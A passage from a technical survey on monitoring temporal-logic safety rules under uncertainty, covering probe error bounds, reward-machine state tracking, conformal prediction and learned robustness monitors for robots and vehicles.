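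A probe with an average error of 0.3 m can still miss a violation. Suppose it reads every distance exactly except at step 2, where it gives 3.0 m instead of 1.5 m. Its average error over the five steps is 0.3 m, but the robustness at step 4 becomes 1.0 instead of −0.5. One reading can be off by as much as n times the average absolute error over n readings, and the formula's value may depend on that reading. Probe studies usually report averages such as R², which are therefore weak evidence that the monitor's verdict is correct.

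Even small random errors bias the formula's value. If the true distance stays at 3 m and the readings have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the smallest of 21 readings is about 2.81 m on average, and the smallest of 100 is about 2.75 m. "Historically" takes a minimum, so noise lowers its value on average, while "once" takes a maximum, so noise raises it. This errs on the side of caution for the pedestrian rule, but it can make "the robot has reached its charger at least once" appear true when it is false.

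The bound makes no assumption about how errors at different steps are related, but it has to hold at all steps together. The pedestrian rule uses four readings at a time (three distances and one speed). If each reading stays within its bound with probability 98.75%, all four do with probability at least 95%, because the four failure probabilities add up to at most 5%. For the 20-step version of the rule, which uses 22 readings, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 72.5%. Conformal prediction can avoid some of this loss by directly bounding the largest error in the window.

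### What the probabilities at single steps leave open

A probe may output a probability instead of a definite answer. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 that the pedestrian was near at step 1, and 0.5 for step 2. The probability of at least one encounter could still be anything from 0.5 to 1:

| How the two steps are related | Example | At least one encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Near at both or at neither | A van hides someone who is standing still | 0.5 |
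| Independent | The steps are from two unrelated trips | 0.75 |
| Near at exactly one of them | Someone crossed quickly, but the time is uncertain | 1.0 |

The probe may be perfectly calibrated in all three cases, meaning that events to which it gives probability 0.5 happen half the time. For n steps with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the general bounds, which go back to George Boole and Maurice Fréchet, are

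$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least once}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i p_i\Big)$$

$$\max\Big(0, \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{at every step}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

These bounds are the tightest possible without information about dependence between steps. If the probability of an encounter is 0.05 at each of 21 steps, the probability of at least one encounter lies between 0.05 and 1. If the steps are independent, it is 0.66. The 0.37 at the start of this section also depends on assuming independence. With 99% accuracy per step, the probability that all 100 readings are correct can be as high as 0.99, if the errors at every step fall in the same runs, or as low as 0, if every run contains exactly one error.

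Applying the robustness rules to probabilities means taking their minima and maxima. For "safe at every step", the minimum is the upper bound above, so it is the highest probability consistent with the readings. A monitor that uses it would report 95% after any number of steps that are each 95% safe.

In *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, Herd, Kelly and Stolle let the person who writes the formula decide whether to treat readings from different steps as independent. In their logic, each reading has three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. "Eventually" and "always" combine the readings from successive steps as evidence about one lasting hypothesis, such as "there is an obstacle". With a common setting, one supporting observation gives a belief of 1/3. If eight such observations are independent, the user can choose an operator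 that adds them up, which gives a belief of 0.8. If they are nearly identical frames, the user can average them instead, which keeps the belief at 1/3. This makes the assumption visible, but the user still has to know which operator fits. The formula's value also becomes a measure of evidence for a lasting hypothesis, which is not the same as the probability that a brief event happened at some step.

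### Digging twice for the same gold

In their work on tracking a reward machine's state under partial observability, Li and colleagues show how a wrong assumption about dependence affects an agent's behaviour. In their simplest environment, a robot must dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but it can't reliably distinguish gold from worthless pyrite. It has only an estimated probability that each grid cell contains gold.

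Take a cell where this estimate is 0.3. After one dig, the probability that the robot has gold is 0.3. A second dig in the same cell adds nothing, since either both digs produce gold or neither does. The method that advances the automaton with probabilities, which Li and colleagues call independent belief updating, treats the digs as separate chances. After k digs its probability is

$$1 - 0.7^k$$

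which is 0.51 after two digs, 0.83 after five and 0.97 after ten, while the correct value stays at 0.3. A robot trained with this method digs in the same place again and again before it goes to the depot.

The naive method replaces each probability with the more likely answer. A nearby cell of pyrite has an estimated 0.6 probability of being gold, so the method counts one dig there as certain gold, and the robot leaves with nothing of value. The third method, temporal dependency modelling, predicts the automaton's state directly from the history. In this small environment, it is equivalent to independent updating that ignores repeated digs in the same cell, so the robot digs in several different cells, which actually improves its chances.

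Two larger environments use images. In Traffic Light, an agent drives through an intersection to collect a package and then returns, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection. In Kitchen, an agent must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore is already done with probability 1/3, but the agent can see this only from inside the kitchen. These are the behaviours that the agents learned:

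| Method | Gold mining | Traffic Light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | digs once at pyrite, then leaves | reverses through the intersection, even on red | enters and does the chores |
| Independent belief updating | digs repeatedly in the same place | waits for green | wanders about outside |
| Temporal dependency modelling | digs in several places | waits for green | enters and does the chores |

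The naive method fails at the traffic light because it rounds the chance of red, which is usually below one half, down to zero. It therefore records "no violation" whenever the agent reverses, and the agent learns to exploit this. In the kitchen, the same rounding happens to help. It labels every chore "not done", which is wrong a third of the time but gives the agent a reason to go in. Independent updating does well at the traffic light because it keeps the uncertainty about red. Outside the kitchen, however, it treats each step as a fresh 1/3 chance that a chore is done, so the probability it gives that the chore was done at some point is $1 - (2/3)^t$ after t steps. This reaches 0.98 after ten steps without any new information.

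Li and colleagues call a method consistent if, with the best possible predictor, it gives the correct probability of every automaton state after every history. With full observability, that predictor gives every predicate's value with certainty, so all three methods just run the automaton. In their counterexample for partial observability, the automaton moves to a final state if a hidden, unchanging fact is true, which has probability 0.5. The naive method must pick one state, so it can't output 0.5. Independent updating gives the final state probability 0.5 and can't lower this when a later observation shows that the fact is false, because no transition leads out of that state.

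This result doesn't guarantee that either method works in practice. Independent updating is consistent in gold mining, which counts as fully observable because the robot's position determines what a dig yields. It still fails there because the robot's estimates are imperfect and their errors repeat. Direct prediction is consistent almost by definition, since the best possible predictor of the automaton's state outputs the right probabilities, but that doesn't show that a network can learn to output them.

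Li and colleagues trained the predictors for the image and robotics environments on 2,000 episodes each, with true labels. Direct prediction gave the most accurate probabilities in every environment, and agents that used it learned about as fast as agents with access to the true predicates. Agents with a recurrent memory but no automaton made little progress. In a fourth environment, where a robot car must touch a pillar of the right colour, all three methods led to good behaviour, but only direct prediction was accurate on randomly generated runs. Good behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a method's predictions are accurate. The trained agents could avoid ambiguous cases by driving closer to the pillars, which a monitor that only watches can't do.

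### A joint belief over the world and the monitor

If a model of the world is available, the monitor can compute the right probabilities instead of learning to predict them. It can use the same belief over pairs of world state x and monitor state q as in the coin problem, but two terms of the update rule change. Digging is an action a, so $P(x \mid x')$ becomes $P(x \mid x', a)$. Whether digging produces gold depends on the whole step from x′ to x, so $L(x)$ becomes $L(x', a, x)$. Summing the updated belief over all x gives the probability of each monitor state.

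For the cell with an estimate of 0.3, the update gives:

| Cell contents and monitor state | Before digging | After one dig | After two digs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold cell, no gold dug yet | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gold cell, gold dug | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pyrite cell, no gold dug yet | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pyrite cell, gold dug | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table also shows where independent updating goes wrong. After one dig, it keeps only two separate probabilities, 0.3 that the cell contains gold and 0.3 that the robot has some. Treating these as independent gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for "gold cell, no gold dug yet", a state that is impossible after a dig. The second dig then moves this 0.21 to "gold dug", which raises the probability of "gold dug" from 0.3 to 0.51.

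The joint belief can be wrong if the world state x leaves out something that causes the same error at many steps, because the update treats observations at different steps as independent given the world states. For example, if a cardboard figure at the roadside looks like a pedestrian in every frame, x must include the possibility of a cardboard figure. Otherwise the update counts each frame as new evidence, and the probability that someone is there soon gets close to 1. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that describing how predicates depend on each other over time is hard in general.

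A joint belief is also specific to one formula. Each update discards the earlier states, so if someone adds a rule during a run, the monitor can't compute what state the new rule's monitor should be in. Rules known from the start can each have their own joint belief. With ten rules of four monitor states each, that takes 40 numbers per world state, but the probability that all ten hold together would need up to about a million, one for each combination of monitor states. Direct prediction is also tied to one formula, since its network learns the states of one automaton. Li and colleagues add that some transitions may be too rare in the training data to learn, and for a safety rule these may well be the violations.

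*Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015) notes that combining a finite world model with an automaton takes only polynomial time when all the model's probabilities are known. The computation gets harder when the model includes choices without probabilities, such as those of another driver who may do anything. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, show that tracking the possible beliefs can then require exponentially growing memory, and they give a tractable algorithm that computes the risk in another way. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) instead checks whether a small automaton over the observations is a correct monitor for a known model. In its driving example, one such automaton raises an alarm after two icy patches in a row.

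### Whether the overestimate matters in practice

Parac and colleagues object that direct prediction needs perfect labels during training, which may not exist outside a simulator. Their method, Prob-IRM, instead learns the reward machine from noisy detections and tracks its state with independent belief updating. They acknowledge that this update overestimates probabilities. In their example, an agent stays in one cell while the coffee detector keeps firing, and the probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96 without any new information. They report that the practical impact was minimal.

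Whether the repeated detections contain information depends on the detector, and the correct probability can be calculated for the two extreme cases:

| Detections in a row in the same cell | Independent belief updating | Correct if the detector repeats its errors | Correct if each detection has a fresh error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.9999 |

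After the first detection, independent updating therefore gives a probability that is too high in one case and too low in the other. It also cannot lower the probability afterward. If the detector fires once and then stays silent in the same cell, the probability should fall back to about 0.02 if errors are fresh, but independent updating leaves it at 0.65. A joint belief that includes the contents of the cell gives the correct probability in all of these cases, provided that it has the correct model of the detector.

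The claim of minimal impact concerns how much reward the agents earned, not how accurate the probabilities were. Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with a handwritten reward machine in most tasks, and the agents always found out for certain whether an episode had ended in success. The error also has little time to build up when an agent keeps moving. The Kitchen agent, however, stood still and profited from the error. A monitor cannot affect how long a car waits beside an ambiguous object, so it seems unwise to rely on the error staying small.

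Prob-IRM also shows that keeping probabilities is better than rounding them with too strict a threshold. In one test, each detection had a 0.8 probability of being correct. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but one of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent learned nothing. At the same noise level, the agent did well on tasks that required visiting up to three places in order, worse with four and very badly with five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to error-free examples becoming exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. A monitor with a known formula avoids this problem.

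*RM-VLM* (2026) also improves the update. It reads the predicates with a vision-language model and accounts for how often that model misses each predicate or reports it falsely. It also adds a prior that links predicates, so that two conditions that can't hold together don't both get a high probability. The prior links only predicates at the same step, so it doesn't solve the problem of a model that makes the same mistake in every frame.

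### Learning the hidden states from simulation

Computing a joint belief requires transition and observation probabilities, which usually have to be estimated from data. Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn them from simulated runs by fitting a hidden Markov model with finitely many states. Their monitor estimates the risk of a violation within a fixed number of steps. If the model is perfect, the estimate with the lowest mean squared error is the average risk over the hidden states, weighted by each state's probability given the observations.

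A learned model's mistakes in rarely visited states can be dangerous. Skurka and colleagues therefore learn an interval for each transition probability, and their monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals would give. If the true model lies within them, the monitor never reports less risk than the ideal monitor. In a test with two robots, monitors with single learned probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the runs, usually by a little, while the interval monitors almost always overestimated it. In a test built around very unlikely states, monitors with single probabilities sometimes gave low risk estimates for highly dangerous runs.

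Another test involves a plane that approaches a runway while ground vehicles cross it, with noisy readings of the vehicles' positions. The monitor raises an alarm when its risk estimate exceeds a threshold. The table gives the error rates averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 (the misses are high even for the ideal monitor because hardly any estimate exceeds the highest thresholds):

| Monitor | Average rate of missed violations | Average rate of false alarms |
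|---|---|---|
| Ideal, with the true model | 0.725 | 0.164 |
| Learned intervals | 0.713 | 0.174 |
| Regression from observations to risk | 0.748 | 0.165 |
| Neural network with conformal prediction | 0.383 | 0.503 |

The interval monitor is closest to the ideal monitor while erring on the cautious side. The conformal monitor misses far fewer violations but raises three times as many false alarms. Skurka and colleagues attribute this to its design, which assumes deterministic dynamics, so the comparison isn't evidence against conformal prediction in general. The interval monitor takes about 20 milliseconds per estimate in one of the robot tests, fast enough for ten frames per second.

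The learner must be given the set of states and the possible transitions in advance, as well as simulated runs that reveal the true states, and this is the harder requirement to meet with latents. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the state variables, the guarantee that learning converges to the ideal monitor no longer applied, and in a snakes-and-ladders game the interval monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. With 10,760 states, all the learned monitors were far from the ideal one, and with 21,520 the experiment didn't finish within 12 hours. The latents of a camera-based world model are continuous vectors with no list of states. Using this method on them requires first grouping them into a manageable number of states, and each group may mix safe and unsafe situations, as the cells in the maze experiment did.

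## Learned robustness monitors and what they are trained to predict

A learned robustness monitor is a predictor trained on labelled runs to give a formula's truth value or robustness from what the system has observed so far. It doesn't need a list of hidden states. During training, a simulator supplies the correct value. In use, the monitor has to infer it, because the formula involves quantities the sensors don't measure, steps that haven't happened yet, or both. Most work on these monitors concerns the future, so a typical formula is "the aircraft stays above 750 metres for the next two seconds".

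The designs differ mainly in what training produces:

| What training produces | What evaluates the formula in use |
|---|---|
| A predictor of the verdict, such as "safe" | The predictor |
| A predictor of one formula's robustness | The predictor |
| A predictor of future states | An ordinary program, applied to the predicted states |
| A readable formula over sensor signals, which stands in for one over hidden variables | An ordinary program, applied to the signals |

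The monitors below take measurements, states or predicates as input, not the latents of a world model, but anyone training a monitor on latents has to make the same choice about what it should predict.

### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a network predicts the robustness of the pedestrian rule over the next few seconds and is sometimes too optimistic. Split conformal prediction turns its past errors into a bound on its next one. The "split" is between runs used for training and runs held out for calibration. For each of the K calibration runs, one computes a score, here the predicted robustness minus the true one, and sorts the scores. If the bound may fail in a share δ of runs, it is the p-th smallest score, where

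$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and it is infinite if p is larger than K. Say there are 19 calibration runs, whose four largest scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and the network now predicts a robustness of 0.6:

| Coverage wanted | p | Bound on the error | True robustness is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 17 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 18 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.9 | −0.3, so the verdict is open |
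| 99% | 20 | infinite | no bound |

This works because, if the new run comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. It exceeds the 18th smallest calibration score only if its rank is 19 or 20, which has probability 10%. The argument assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. It assumes nothing about the network, so the bound holds even for a bad network, although it will then be too wide to be useful.

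The guarantee holds on average over runs and over the random choice of calibration runs, not for each situation separately. If 80% of drives are by day, a bound that holds in every daytime drive and half of the night drives has 90% coverage. The guarantee no longer applies if the source of the data changes, such as to a new city or camera. Frames from one drive are not exchangeable with frames from another, so 36,000 frames from a single hour don't count as 36,000 calibration examples.

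### Predicting a verdict

The first neural predictive monitors gave yes-or-no answers. The monitor in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) predicts whether a system will enter an unsafe region within a fixed number of steps, given only the system's last few noisy measurements. For example, it receives only the altitude of a helicopter model that has 28 state variables. Simulation provides the true states and the yes-or-no labels.

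They compared two designs. The end-to-end monitor is a convolutional network that maps the measurements straight to a verdict. Its training loss is cross-entropy, which penalizes confident wrong answers most. The two-step monitor has one network that reconstructs the states, trained on squared error, and another that classifies the reconstructed states, trained on cross-entropy. A last round of training adjusts both networks together, so that the classifier learns to cope with the reconstruction's mistakes. Each design had 50,000 training sequences per system and 10,000 for testing. These are the results for five of the six systems:

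| System | Accuracy, end-to-end | Accuracy, two-step | Verdicts rejected, end-to-end | Verdicts rejected, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 96.3% | 98.4% | 27.3% | 10.0% |
| Coupled oscillators | 99.2% | 99.7% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Three water tanks | 98.9% | 98.9% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| Enzyme reactions | 98.9% | 99.2% | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| Helicopter | 99.6% | 99.8% | 8.5% | 4.0% |

The two-step monitor has an advantage in training because it learns from the true states as well as the verdicts. It helped most with the pendulum, where the only measurement is a noisy reading of the energy. It did not improve accuracy with the tanks, where the sensors measure all three levels. With latents, the analogous choice is between training a probe to predict the verdict directly and training probes to predict the physical state first.

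The monitor uses conformal prediction a second time to decide which verdicts to reject. It compares the classifier's output with its outputs on the calibration data, which gives one number for how well "safe" fits and another for "unsafe". A small linear classifier learns from such numbers which verdicts are probably wrong. On the helicopter, the two-step monitor made 16 errors in 10,000 tests. The linear classifier rejected all 16, along with nearly 400 correct verdicts. Rejecting that many correct verdicts may be acceptable if a rejection triggers a slower check, but much less so if it triggers an emergency landing.

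Cairoli and colleagues also tested windows cut from the same simulated run, which breaks the exchangeability assumption, and found coverage still close to its target. This is reassuring for those systems, but it doesn't guarantee coverage.

### Verdicts that can be "unknown"

A later design builds the option of not answering into the network itself. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate*, use Kleene's three-valued logic, whose values are true, false and unknown. "False and unknown" is false, because the missing value cannot change the result, while "true and unknown" is unknown. A monitor should handle a predicate this way when a van blocks the view needed to evaluate it.

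The monitor is a recurrent circuit of two-input logic gates. At each step it receives the current predicates and its hidden values, which all start as unknown, and outputs a verdict and new hidden values. Gradient descent can't train logic gates directly, so during training each gate is a polynomial with nine coefficients. Afterwards, a search replaces the polynomials with truth tables, one gate at a time, choosing the tables that best preserve the network's verdicts on the training runs.

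The training labels are the formula's robustness on the complete run, rounded to true, false or unknown. One version computes the robustness from exact predicate values and then rounds the result. The other rounds the predicate values first and then evaluates the formula. Rounding first can turn a definite label into "unknown" but can never turn true into false, so it doesn't train the circuit to give a verdict that its rounded inputs cannot support.

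Damera and colleagues tested both versions on 816 runs of a simulated robot in a maze, each 20 steps long, with six nested formulas. In one of them, the robot must keep heading for the goal until it arrives within three steps, and this must hold now and at each of the next three steps. The averages over the six formulas were:

| Monitor | Correct verdicts | Verdicts not reversed when one predicate is hidden |
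|---|---|---|
| Exact evaluation on the steps so far | 38.2% | not tested |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 71.4% | 91.3% |
| Circuit, robustness rounded last | 69.8% | 91.7% |
| Circuit, predicates rounded first | 64.0% | 96.7% |

Exact evaluation does badly because the formulas depend on steps that haven't happened yet. The learned monitors recover much of the lost performance by learning how such runs usually continue, but about 70% is still far too low for a safety alarm. The circuits trade some accuracy for better behaviour when inputs are missing.

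That better behaviour is only partly guaranteed. If losing an input can't switch any single gate between true and false, it can't switch the whole circuit either. But only 76% to 86% of the gates in the trained circuits belonged to the set Damera and colleagues were aiming for, whose gates have this property, so the proof doesn't cover the complete circuits. Restricting the search to that set from the start reduced accuracy too much.

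They also derive the number of hidden values from the formula by adding up the lengths of its time windows, counting "until" twice. For the maze formula above, the sum is 12. A memory that stores every recent value needs this many, but a memory that counts can be smaller, so the sum is not the minimum they present it as. For the 20-step pedestrian rule, the sum is 21. A monitor with true-or-false inputs only has to track how many steps ago the last encounter was. That number has 21 possible values, so three three-valued digits, which can represent 27, are enough. The sum is still a more useful starting size for a network than a guess.

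### Predicting the robustness of one formula

Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022), in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, trained networks to predict robustness instead of a verdict. The systems they monitor have random dynamics. The monitor predicts a range because one state can lead to futures with different robustness values.

The training data contain 50 simulated futures for each state, with the formula's robustness computed on each future. A network learns to predict three quantiles of these values: the 5% quantile, the median and the 95% quantile. For the quantile at level α, a prediction that is too low by e adds αe to the training loss, and one that is too high by e adds (1 − α)e. At α = 0.05, predicting too high adds 19 times as much as predicting too low by the same amount, so the loss is smallest when only 5% of the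 outcomes lie below the prediction. The range between the outer quantiles should contain 90% of futures, but a trained network's range may contain more or fewer. Conformal prediction corrects this using calibration examples, each scored by how far its true robustness lies outside the range (negative if it lies inside). Both ends of every range are then moved by the appropriate quantile of these scores, outward if it is positive and inward if it is negative. The monitor labels a state safe if its range is entirely above zero, unsafe if it is entirely below zero, and uncertain if it contains zero.

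The test systems were an automated anaesthesia pump, a heated tank with pumps that can fail, buildings with up to eight heated rooms, and networks of up to six genes. For single formulas, fewer than 4% of the ranges led to a wrong classification. The ranges were on average 34% wider than the true ones. The monitor for a safety formula on the anaesthesia pump performed worst. Its ranges were 2.7 times as wide as necessary and still contained only 88% of the outcomes, and it classified 2.5% of the test states as safe when the true range was not entirely safe. When Cairoli and colleagues applied the monitors to successive states of a single run, the ranges followed the changes in robustness but tended to be slightly too narrow or too wide.

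Each monitor works only for the formula it was trained on, and training one took between 30 minutes and six hours, not counting the simulations. Trained monitors can be reused for formulas that combine theirs with "and", "or" and "not", but not with temporal operators. For "φ and ψ", one takes the smaller of the two lower ends and the smaller of the two upper ends, then recalibrates on data for the combined formula. But a monitor for "the pedestrian is near" can't be turned into one for "the pedestrian was near at some time in the last three steps".

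### Predicting states and evaluating the formula afterwards

If the network predicts future states instead, an ordinary program can evaluate any formula on them. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to account for the network's errors.

The direct method calibrates the robustness, as in the example with 19 runs. A new formula doesn't require retraining the network, only recomputing the scores on the stored calibration runs. The indirect method calibrates the states. It finds an error bound for each future step, takes the worst value of each atomic predicate within those bounds, and combines these values with the usual minima and maxima. This gives a lower bound on the formula's robustness, for the same reason that decoding errors don't grow as they pass through a formula. Unlike the direct method, it also shows which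 predicate might fail and when.

The indirect method needs more data than the direct one because Lindemann and colleagues allow each of the H future steps a failure rate of only δ/H, to keep the total failure rate at δ. They tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter that must stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps, with δ = 0.05. Each step may then fail in only 0.025% of runs, so by the formula for p the indirect method needs at least 3,999 calibration runs to give a finite bound, while the direct method needs 19. They had 5,680 runs, so the bound at each step was the largest error in any of them. The indirect method gave lower robustness estimates, but both methods worked as intended on 100 test flights. The direct bound held in 96 of them, against a target of 95%.

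In a driving simulator, where runs are slow to collect, they had only 200 calibration runs for each of two lane-keeping controllers and used the direct method alone. They used the same state predictors for two formulas, one that limits how far the car may stray from the lane's centre and one that requires it to return soon after straying. For the distance limit, the bound held in 95 of 100 test runs with each controller. One run that the monitor had certified as safe violated the limit.

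A certificate's 95% guarantee applies across all runs, not to the certified runs alone. If the monitor certifies only one run in ten, up to 5% of all runs could be wrongly certified, which is half of the certified runs. Anyone who relies on certificates should therefore measure the error rate among certified runs.

### When deployment differs from calibration

A robot calibrated in a simulator and then used in a kitchen violates the exchangeability assumption on its first day. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, extended both methods to this case. Their version needs an upper limit ε on how much the distribution of runs has changed. One possible measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. The rule for the bound then becomes

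$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon) \rceil$$

With the 19 scores from before, 90% coverage and ε = 0.05, p rises from 18 to 19 and the bound from 0.4 to 0.9. At ε = 0.1 the bound is infinite, however many calibration runs there are. This limit is unavoidable without further assumptions, because if one deployment run in ten is of a kind that never occurred in calibration, the calibration data can't show how large the errors in those runs will be.

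Zhao and colleagues also removed the division by H. They divide the error at each future step by a typical error size for that step, and the largest result is the run's score. A single bound on this score covers all steps together, and another version bounds the errors in the atomic predicates in the same way. The older indirect method would have tolerated a shift of less than 0.00025 in the F-16 example.

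They tested the extension on an F-16 example where the random variation in altitude had a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in deployment. The ordinary direct method fell short of the 80% coverage target, but the robust one, with ε = 0.142, reached it. A second test used a simulated robot arm that carries a box past a human inspector and must move slowly while the box is near the inspector, much like the pedestrian rule. The shift was a one-centimetre change along each axis in the box's starting position. The indirect versions all exceeded 80% coverage, but this was a mild test because the shift was so small.

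Choosing ε is the weak point. For the robot arm, Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs of each kind, but anyone with 800 complete deployment runs could calibrate on those directly. They made the estimate to check the theory and suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter in practice, in which case the guarantee depends on how accurately ε is guessed.

### Finding a formula that the sensors can evaluate

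A mined monitor replaces the original formula with one that can be evaluated on the available signals, rather than predicting hidden quantities. *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated car that uses a camera to follow another car. The true requirement is that the distance between the cars always stays between 5 and 15 metres, but the monitor has no distance reading, only signals such as the number of black pixels in the image.

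The procedure has four steps:

1. Simulate many drives, label each as safe or unsafe using the true distance, and cut off the last 100 steps so that the monitor has to give a warning in advance.
2. Start from a random formula over the observable signals, with at most seven operators and predicates, and fit its thresholds and time limits to the labelled drives.
3. Replace random parts of the formula and fit again, keeping changes that lower the cost and, early in the search, some that raise it.
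4. Repeat this on ten batches of 200 drives, and add up the robustness of the ten resulting formulas. A positive sum means "safe".

This works when violations are rare because the cost function treats safe and unsafe drives separately. For each group, it adds the share of drives that the formula gets wrong, half the average size of the robustness in those errors, and a penalty of 2 if the share exceeds 70%. Plain accuracy would reward a formula that calls every drive safe, but the cost function gives it a value of at least 3.

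In the car-following test, where about 15% of drives were unsafe, the mined monitors detected 53 of the 69 violations on average. Of the three older methods in the comparison, two detected none and the other detected two. In another test, a car had to change lanes before it reached some traffic cones, and about 5% of drives were unsafe:

| Method | Accuracy | Share of violations detected |
|---|---|---|
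| Mined formulas, robustness added up | 93% | 96% |
| Majority vote of decision trees | 94% | 4% |
| Decision tree that builds a temporal formula | 94% | 0% |
| Enumeration of temporal formulas | 94% | 4% |

The monitor that detected nearly all the violations had the lowest accuracy.

One mined formula requires that, from some point after step 321, the image contains fewer than 38 black pixels. Nesterini and colleagues interpret this as a rule against getting too close to a dark object. An engineer can read the formula and see that it depends on the colour of obstacles and might fail with a white van. Another formula included the condition that the number of orange pixels is not negative, which is always true. Mining ten formulas took about 16 hours for the car-following case, though evaluating them is fast. In the test, the monitor made one decision per drive, exactly 100 steps before the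 end. On a real road nobody knows when the drive will end, so the monitor would have to decide at every step, and its false alarms could add up.

### New formulas, missing labels and rare violations

| Target | What a new formula requires | What the training data must contain | How rare violations affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, end-to-end | a new network | measurements and verdicts | it can score well while missing them all |
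| Verdict, from reconstructed states | a new classifier | true states and verdicts | the same, for the classifier |
| Three-valued verdict | a new circuit | predicates and their later values | the test runs were chosen to balance the labels |
| Robustness of one formula | a new network, except for "and", "or" and "not" | states and simulated futures | near misses also carry information |
| Future states | at most a new calibration | sequences of true states | forecasts may be worst in unusual runs |
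| Formula over sensor signals | a new search | signals and verdicts | the cost counts safe and unsafe runs separately |

Only an end-to-end verdict or a mined formula can be learned without state labels, and both still require verdicts for training. In these experiments, a simulator determined the verdicts from the true states. People could instead watch recordings of real drives and judge whether the driver broke the rule in each one, which is much less work than labelling distances in every frame.

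Conformal prediction alone can meet its coverage target and still miss every violation if violations are rare. If 5% of runs are unsafe, a monitor that always predicts "safe" has exactly 95% coverage. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2023) points to a variant that calibrates each label separately, so that the guarantee also holds among unsafe runs. By the rule for p, 95% coverage then requires at least 19 unsafe calibration runs. That takes about 380 runs in total if 5% are unsafe, and about 19,000 if one in a thousand is.

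Training on robustness values makes better use of the same data than training on verdicts. A drive that passes a pedestrian with five centimetres to spare has the verdict "safe", but its small robustness value shows that it was almost a violation. The network can learn from thousands of such drives what leads towards the limit, though its extrapolation beyond the limit still has to be tested on actual violations.

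Predicting states is the most flexible choice when rules change often, but the network must then predict every detail of the state, including those that no rule uses. The semantic-basis monitor of Hoxha and colleagues predicts only a fixed set of values, from which a program can evaluate many formulas.

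## A calibrated monitor for many formulas at once

Operators may want to change the rules for each mission without retraining the monitor. Hoxha and colleagues at Toyota's North American research arm and ETH Zürich asked what a network should predict from images so that a simple program can compute the robustness of every formula in a large family. Their experiments, published in May 2026, also provide the most direct comparison so far between decoding atomic predicates at each step and directly predicting their combinations over time.

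### What the network's output must contain

One option is the predicate history, the buffer of 119 values (seven predicates over 17 steps). It supports every formula that is built with "and", "or", "once" and "historically" and looks back at most 16 steps.

The other option starts from a fixed list of building blocks. In the experiments, each building block applies "historically" or "once" to one predicate, over a window from 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps ago to the present. With two operators, seven predicates and five windows, there are 70 building blocks. The family consists of these and every formula that combines them with "and" and "or". The semantic basis is the vector of the 70 robustness values. For example, the formula "the robot reached its goal at some time in the last 16 steps, and has kept clear of people for the last 4" has a robustness equal to the smaller of two entries in this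 vector.

Hoxha and colleagues require a formula's decoder, the function that computes the formula from the vector, to have two properties. Raising an entry must never lower the result, and changing every entry by at most e must change the result by at most e. Minima and maxima have both properties.

They prove that the semantic basis is the minimum for its family, meaning that any other vector that supports the family contains at least as much information. The semantic basis supports the family because "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. It is the minimum because each building block is itself a formula in the family, so any vector that supports the family must have a decoder for each building block, and running all 70 decoders produces the semantic basis.

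The theorem depends on the chosen family, and the family used here leaves out some simple rules. The pedestrian rule needs "far for the last three steps" and "slow now". The first is a building block, but the second isn't because the shortest window covers two steps. The monitor could use "slow now and one step ago" instead. A certificate for this stricter rule is also valid for the original, but a vehicle that has only just slowed down wouldn't get one. The family also leaves out "since", so it can't express the school-bus duty.

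Although the semantic basis contains the minimum information, a vector that contains more information can have fewer entries to predict. One such vector holds the last three readings of each predicate and its minimum and maximum over each of the three longer windows, for a total of 9 × 7 = 63 entries. It supports the whole family because the minima and maxima over the two shorter windows can be computed from the last three readings. It also supports the pedestrian rule.

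### Comparison with predictive state representations

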